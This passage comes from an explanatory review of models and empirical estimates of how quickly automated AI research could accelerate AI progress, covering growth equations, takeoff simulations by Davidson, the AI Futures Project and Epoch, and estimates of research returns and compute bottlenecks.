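The model assumes that λ stays the same however large the workforce gets. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. In practice, they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and extra engineers can't remove the wait between steps.

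Trammell therefore adds another quantity, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

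AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but there could still be a limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Until someone does this on a large scale, an r above 1 is weaker evidence for an explosion than the table implies.

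### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the standard model, any growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and he shows that whether faster-than-exponential growth is singular depends on the form of the equation.

He replaces the power of A with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

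t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if the integral is finite, as it is for A^1.2, the function in the first row of the table. Growth isn't singular under dA/dt = A log A, even though the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Under that equation, the number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals. If the interval is a year, A might go from a thousand to a million in the first year, a trillion in the second and 10²⁴ in the third, but it is still finite at every date.

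Ord thinks such growth could arise if researchers benefited slightly from one another's discoveries, so that each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He admits that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent such growth.

Ord's second argument applies much more broadly. In the standard equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but real loops run in rounds, because someone has to develop and install an improved AI system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds never take less than a month, at most 120 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are.

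Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvements they bring. Growth is singular if and only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and the second means that those rounds raise A above every finite level. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

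The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose that AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. This infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if the rounds shrink more slowly than this. It is finite if the second round takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on. If they instead take a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit.

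Singular growth isn't necessarily faster than other growth over any period people would care about. In one of Ord's examples, which isn't singular, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In another, which is singular, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A.

But if A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, the first process takes A past 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. In the second, A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but half a year earlier it has risen by only about 500. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what a model requires than for predicting how soon AI would overtake people.

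Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If the rounds in Solomonoff's example can't take less than a month, computers become 32 times as fast in a little under four years, and after that their speed doubles every month. Growth is then only exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord expects a similar sequence in AI. Progress would accelerate while generation times fall, continue at a fast exponential rate once they stop falling, and eventually level off as AI approaches some limit.

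Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit in a model with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research. He defines a reproduction number, the ratio of how much an improvement helps later research to how much harder further progress has become. As with Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, gains build up only if this number is above 1. Faster research speeds up the growth only to a point, because a gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, gains can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are.

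### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can improve itself through software, through better chip designs or by expanding and improving chip production. These loops differ greatly in generation time.

| Loop | What AI improves | What a round has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model | Seconds for some tools, months for a large training run |
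| Chip design | The layout of chips that existing factories can make | Design, testing and manufacture of the new chips |
| Chip production | Manufacturing processes, machinery and the number of factories | Years of construction, or decades for a new way of printing circuits |

The software loop gets most of the attention because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can use a better system for research almost immediately.

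However, the shortest loops also tend to stop producing gains soonest. An AI agent might redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, every few seconds. Ord expects the gains to end quickly if the model itself never changes. Slower loops can improve the system much more in each round, so a takeoff could begin with software and later depend on chips.

With the chip loops, C is also no longer fixed. In the last row of the table of doubling times, λ is 0.8, β is 1 and software progress slows down. If each doubling of software efficiency also led to 19% more compute, a quarter of a doubling, total research labour would rise by 1.25 doublings. Since 0.8 × 1.25 is exactly 1, this would offset β and progress would no longer slow down. Any more compute than that would make progress accelerate, though no faster than the extra chips arrived.

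*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research sectors that improve one another, and to an economy that spends part of its growing output on research. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

The same can be true of companies. In another version of Burtsev's model, improvements spread from one developer to another. Suppose an improvement at either of two similar companies leads to another 0.6 times as large at the same company and one 0.5 times as large at its rival. Alone, each company's improvements would die out, but together the companies have a reproduction number of 1.1. In terms of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, this would be an explosion that no single project could have produced. The model also implies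 that a company could slow its rivals' progress, and possibly its own, by keeping its methods secret.

### Would retraining stop the software loop?

Developers train leading models largely from scratch. If every round needed another three-month training run, the generation time could never fall below three months.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time on the same chips. This works only if the shorter run can still use all the chips at once.

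The note assumes that software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast, which is also what a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 imply. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time, which uses up a sixth doubling. In the 7.7-year example, each doubling would then take 0.89 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.87 times, raising the total to about 9.2 years.

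Retraining affects the most extreme scenarios more. If research would otherwise go twice as fast after one doubling, it takes two doublings when developers also have to shorten the training runs.

The note's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. It starts when AI has just automated all AI research and progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. With one set of assumptions, software efficiency reaches infinity in five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

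The estimates differ because the simpler calculation assumes developers have been shortening their training runs all along, while the spreadsheet assumes research has sped up but the runs haven't become shorter. Retraining would therefore matter most if full automation arrived suddenly. If AI takes over research gradually, as Christiano expects, companies will have time to shorten the runs first. They will also have a strong incentive to do so, because a model that takes three months to train may be out of date when it is finished.

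Developers could also avoid some of the retraining by improving a model's instructions and tools, giving it a short round of additional training or modifying parts of it. Forethought thinks that with these methods and shorter training runs, retraining is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

That is plausible for an explosion that stays finite. But Trammell points out that some calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so adding chips can't shorten the run indefinitely. Training runs will probably reach some minimum length, which would end singular growth through retraining.

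### More researchers or better ones

When A rises in the standard model, the same chips can run more AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". The standard model omits the process Good described, in which machines design better machines.

Ord treats the model as roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right, but the bound is too high if the extra copies can't all do useful work at once.

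If A measures training efficiency instead, a higher A gives the developer a more capable system, and L = C·A holds only if ability translates proportionally into a number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. It is also hard to avoid, because existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, while the simplest derivation of the threshold uses the efficiency of running a model.

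Tadepalli treats the two kinds of improvement separately and finds that an explosion needs both. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, all indispensable, and AI can do nine. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can go only ten times as fast, because moving all the human researchers to the tenth task gives it only ten times as many people.

AI therefore has to keep learning to do more of the remaining work. But if AI can do more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed amount of compute leaves less for each task. Tadepalli calculates a return, similar to r, for each kind of improvement, and progress accelerates in the long run only if the smaller return is above 1.

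Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic efficiency could improve at an accelerating rate without AI capabilities also accelerating, for example if there were a hard ceiling on what models could do.

Reaching infinity on some measure of AI wouldn't necessarily mean reaching superintelligence either. If an AI system makes an error once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and then never, the number of tasks between errors has become infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord makes a similar point about compute. Current training methods work best when a computer can check the answers, so even a system with unlimited effective compute might do poorly in fields that lack a reliable way to grade its work.

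## Simulations of how long takeoff would last

The growth equation shows what makes AI progress accelerate, but calculating how long takeoff would last requires specific inputs. A modeller has to decide where takeoff starts and ends, how much AI improves in between and how fast it is improving at the start. Most of these inputs are very uncertain, so modellers usually draw a random value for each, run the model and repeat this many times. If takeoff lasts less than a year in a quarter of the runs, they report a 25% chance of that.

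### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI, using the human brain as a guide, and forecast when the largest training run would reach that level. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at a steady rate. In Davidson's 2023 model, which he summarises in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, their rates of improvement depend on research spending, and AI does a growing share of the research.

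Two inputs to Davidson's model determine how much AI must improve. One is the compute needed to train AGI, for which his median estimate was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The other is how much more effective compute AI needs to perform 100% of cognitive tasks than to perform 20%, the range over which he mainly measures takeoff. His best guess was 10,000 times as much.

At each step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can do at that level. It adds the AI's labour to that of human researchers in software and chip design, then uses the growth equation to update algorithms and hardware. The next step starts from the higher effective compute.

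Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years to close at fivefold growth a year and two years at hundredfold growth. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The 10,000 is a guess, and Davidson gave reasons why it could be far too high or too low. It could be too high because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of our tasks, a model three times larger, trained with ten times the compute, might be enough to close the gap. But the number could be too low if some tasks are much easier to automate than others. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with machines that were nowhere near able to do the rest.

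Davidson gave these probabilities, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower in the column for AI research because the measured period starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to take over research tasks sooner than tasks in the wider economy, so research would already be moving quickly by the time AI could do a fifth of those other tasks.

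The last column shows how much the results depend on the compute needed for AGI. If AGI is fairly easy to build, companies can still speed up training by using a larger share of the world's chips, and chip design is further from its limits. If it is very hard to build, they may have used up both options before takeoff starts. The amount of duplicated work also matters. According to *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, cutting λ, the exponent for duplicated work, from 0.7 to 0.1 delays AGI by about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings. That is a modest delay for such a drastic change, since doubling the number of researchers speeds up work by only 7% when λ is 0.1.

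Davidson's numbers are now mostly out of date. His settings implied AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model with updated figures gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### After AI has taken over the research

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden examine what happens once AI does all the research, which Davidson didn't design the 2023 model to describe. They define full automation as the point at which a company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour. They assume that from then on, compute stays fixed and nobody pauses the work to check that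 it is safe or legal.

The model has three main inputs:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research effort.** r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This version of r already allows for the fact that research needs compute as well as labour, and the threshold is still 1.
- **Distance to the limits.** Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before no further improvement is possible.

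Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency was doubling every three months before full automation. With the median speed-up, the first doubling afterwards takes about 11 days. The simulation then uses r to calculate whether the next doubling takes more or less time. It lowers r slightly after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress can therefore accelerate at first and later slow to a halt.

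In about 60% of simulation runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress happens in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. In about 40% of runs, at least three years' worth happens in four months, and in about 10%, at least ten years' worth does. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in a year unless AI finds a radically different way to make progress.

The initial speed-up largely explains the first result. Software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one, with compute fixed, takes six years' worth of software progress. An initial eightfold speed-up is more than enough if progress merely keeps that pace. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year would require software to improve twenty times as fast on average. Progress would usually have to keep accelerating for much of the year,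 which requires both a high r and distant limits.

Both the speed-up and the limits are partly guesses. Five AI researchers estimated how much AI of this kind would speed up overall progress. Their average was a factor of 5, which implies a factor of about 10 for software alone. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the average implied a factor of 28. For the limits, Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do, and then guess how much more efficient it could become.

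### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its supplement *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or extra compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed of software progress with AI's help |
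|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

The superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer on coding tasks but is 30 times as fast and can run in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. The superhuman AI researcher can also choose the experiments.

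In the simulation, the speed-up rises gradually between milestones, so four years of human work takes a median of about four months. The same work would take nearly ten months at a constant 5 times the normal speed and two months at 25 times. The median gaps between milestones add up to 118 years of human work, which would take 13 months in the forecast.

These medians are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the last gap runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The first gap affects more of the forecast than the table shows. They used their four-year estimate for it to work out how quickly returns would diminish, then used that result to estimate some of the later gaps, so an error in the first estimate would carry through the forecast. Four forecasters at FutureSearch gave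 a median of 0.55 years for the first step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden's calculations suggest roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. AI progress on the scenario's quantitative measures has been about 75% as fast as predicted, according to a July 2026 update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

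### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a three-stage model that covers both the arrival of advanced AI and the takeoff after it. The first stage ends when AI fully automates coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating AI's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes with a given probability. The second stage ends when AI also matches the best researchers' "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and its abilities rise towards a limit. Compute can grow throughout.

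Research taste matters so much here because the supply of compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Once coding takes little effort, the company gains little from doing more of it, but can still gain by choosing better experiments. Takeoff is fastest if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

With Lifland's median settings, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's runs. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The two forecasts differ mostly because the new model uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste, which the group based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

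With the same settings, the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within one year and 43% within three. Lifland's own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure much more because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would take longer to have an effect.

### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to forecast this milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a programmer's output. They also began to simulate the training runs that put software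 improvements into practice, which made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower.

In a simple version of the uplift method, the forecast date for automated coding is sensitive to how fast uplift is assumed to grow. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be November 2027, six months earlier.

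The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of such a speedup by then at less than 4%.

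They kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

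Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step, in which the model treats getting from superhuman AI research to superhuman general ability as one more research problem. AI may first need data from other fields that it can't gather quickly, and measurements of research inside Anthropic can't show whether it does. The AI Futures Project itself calls the model's conversion from research skill to general ability very rough. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic increased its compute for experiments unusually fast, in which case AI's labour explains less of the acceleration.

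Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift such dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the new evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely but that compute could still prevent one.

### A model of the whole economy

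*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a forecast of AI development with a model of economic growth in which investors decide how much to spend. Investment pays for compute, compute produces more capable AI, and the AI automates more tasks. This raises output, which pays for further investment. Building too much too quickly costs extra, and the tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much automating the others raises output.

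The main output is economic growth. With default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, about eight times the recent rate. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* describes this forecast as astonishing. Four years of such growth would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. With median settings, AGI doesn't arrive until 2034, so growth takes off years before AI can do everything.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that Epoch expected explosive growth but was surprised by how quickly it came in GATE. Investment can multiply AI workers much faster than the human population grows, and the result depends heavily on how many tasks they can do. The early growth is hard to believe partly because GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social friction, as *On not feeling the AGI* points out. That omission is more serious for GATE than for a model of research inside one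 company, because GATE's loop depends on businesses throughout the economy adopting AI.

### Do the models hide guesswork?

A figure such as 38% comes from putting guesses into equations and counting the results, not from measurement. More runs make the count more exact but don't improve the guesses. The spread of results also doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how large such errors can be. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence about AI. The old model had a bug, and it also implied, without the group noticing, that software improvements wouldn't get harder to find. The "less than 4%" of August 2026 also points to an error, since either the forecasts were too narrow or METR's estimate is too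 high.

The modellers admit most of this. Davidson and Houlden include "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations and put little faith in the specific numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to their forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to do without it. They argue that everyone who forecasts takeoff has to guess, and that a model at least shows which guesses lead to which conclusions. Anyone who disagrees can change the inputs on a public website. The group also thinks that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

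This is a good reason to build models, but a weaker reason to quote their probabilities. Writing down the assumptions made it possible to find the hidden one about software. But readers can only adjust the inputs that the modellers provide, and Kokotajlo himself trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of automated coding. In December 2025 he thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular input.

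METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model had 33 and GATE has over 40. In the METR model's median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most runs AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. This happens without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, so the forecast of extremely powerful AI in the 2030s doesn't depend on those parts of the AI Futures Model, although that model's fastest takeoffs do.

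Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on some of the same guesses. For example, Davidson and Houlden based their initial speed-up partly on interviews and estimates from *AI 2027*.

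## Estimates of whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Many of the simulations' most important inputs were guesses, including r, the returns to research effort. Several researchers have tried to estimate r, or something that plays the same role, from data. Most of their central estimates are so close to the threshold for acceleration that a modest change in method can reverse the conclusion about whether progress would accelerate.

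### Returns to research in three fields

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Estimating r requires measuring how much software improved and how much research went into improving it. Ho and Whitfill measured improvement using existing estimates of how quickly each field's software had become more efficient. Nobody has a direct count of research effort, so they used each field's publication record as a stand-in.

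The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. But the 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, which is the only range entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues worked out how fast progress would accelerate if these estimates held and nothing else got in the way. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take:

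4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is conservative in starting from today's pace, since a company that had just automated all its research would probably start faster. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

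Publication records are also an imperfect measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision, so counting only language researchers misses some of the effort behind these models. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, the true r is higher than the estimate. But compute grew enormously over the same period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have required the extra compute. In that case, r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

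Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research inputs at OpenAI since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and compute made up roughly two thirds of research spending. Weighted by their shares of spending, the two inputs together grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1.

That figure counts compute as part of research effort, but compute doesn't grow in an explosion driven by software alone. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, a simple economic model implies that 1% more labour raises research effort by only a third of 1%. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r by three therefore puts every central estimate well below 1. Whether this correction is right depends on how much researchers can achieve without extra compute.

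### Can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, but at some point they may have to test an idea at full scale. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute. It is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case whichever is scarcer eventually limits progress.

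The value of σ makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a company spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, and AI then multiplies its research labour by a million while compute stays fixed. Before any allowance for duplicated work, total research effort rises as follows:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 170,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
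| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by comparing research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by an even larger percentage. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

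But an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, this time using as an input the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest models. Although each unit of compute became cheaper, models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

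If that second result is right, an explosion without extra compute is very unlikely. Progress could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The exact ratio matters little, but whether it changed over time matters a lot. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments a company could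 run never varies in the data, so the estimate of −0.10 deserves little weight.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't reliable either. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair.

### Multiplying elasticities around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly each part of the loop responds to the part before it, so they don't have to specify exactly how people, AI systems and compute combine. An elasticity measures this kind of response as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For example, if 1% more labour raises research output by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

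To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. AI progress can go on accelerating without more people or compute if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1.

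They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Past models suggest that 1% more effective compute raises the score by about 0.065 points, so each extra point requires algorithms to become about 15% more efficient. If the return to research is 1, that gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop then sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

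There is almost no direct evidence of how much each point of capability adds to research, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required a total uplift of more than ninefold.

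The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research as a whole would also speed up less than the engineers' work, because it needs compute as well as labour. Both points suggest the average was below 9%.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness to researchers was probably accelerating. Suppose the uplift reached 1.5 after the first ten points and then rose to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

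The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that the efficiency of the whole process of building AI systems rises tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. Another estimate, that efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year for large models, puts the threshold at about 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

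### Naam's sceptical reading

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent, according to Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

This is compatible with the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, since 9% is only 60% of what the loop needs. Less generous assumptions about uplift make the loop look far weaker. In a survey they cite, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. An uplift of 1.4 over 16 points is only about 2% per point, which would make the loop about seven times too weak. An uplift of 2 is about 4% per point. Thomas Kwa argues in *Notes* (2026), METR's collection of rough research updates, that the uplift of individual researchers at Anthropic is plausibly above 2, which would make the loop at most about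 three and a half times too weak.

The sceptical reading is also compatible with the higher estimates of r, because the two describe different stages of automation. Ho and Whitfill's r applies after AI has taken over all the research, when better software would translate fully into more research labour. While people still do much of the work, each improvement in AI adds less research labour. The loop could therefore be several times too weak to sustain itself today and still be strong enough after full automation, if compute doesn't limit it.

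### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli tries to estimate the strength of the loop during the transition, while AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. An explosion requires two returns to exceed 1, one for using compute more efficiently and one for taking on more tasks:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort]

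Here σ measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so the tasks are complements. The closer σ is to zero, the more the remaining human tasks hold back everything else, and the faster AI has to take them over.

Efficiency returns are the easier of the two to calculate. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been doubling about 1.24 times a year, and Tadepalli's combined estimate is that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

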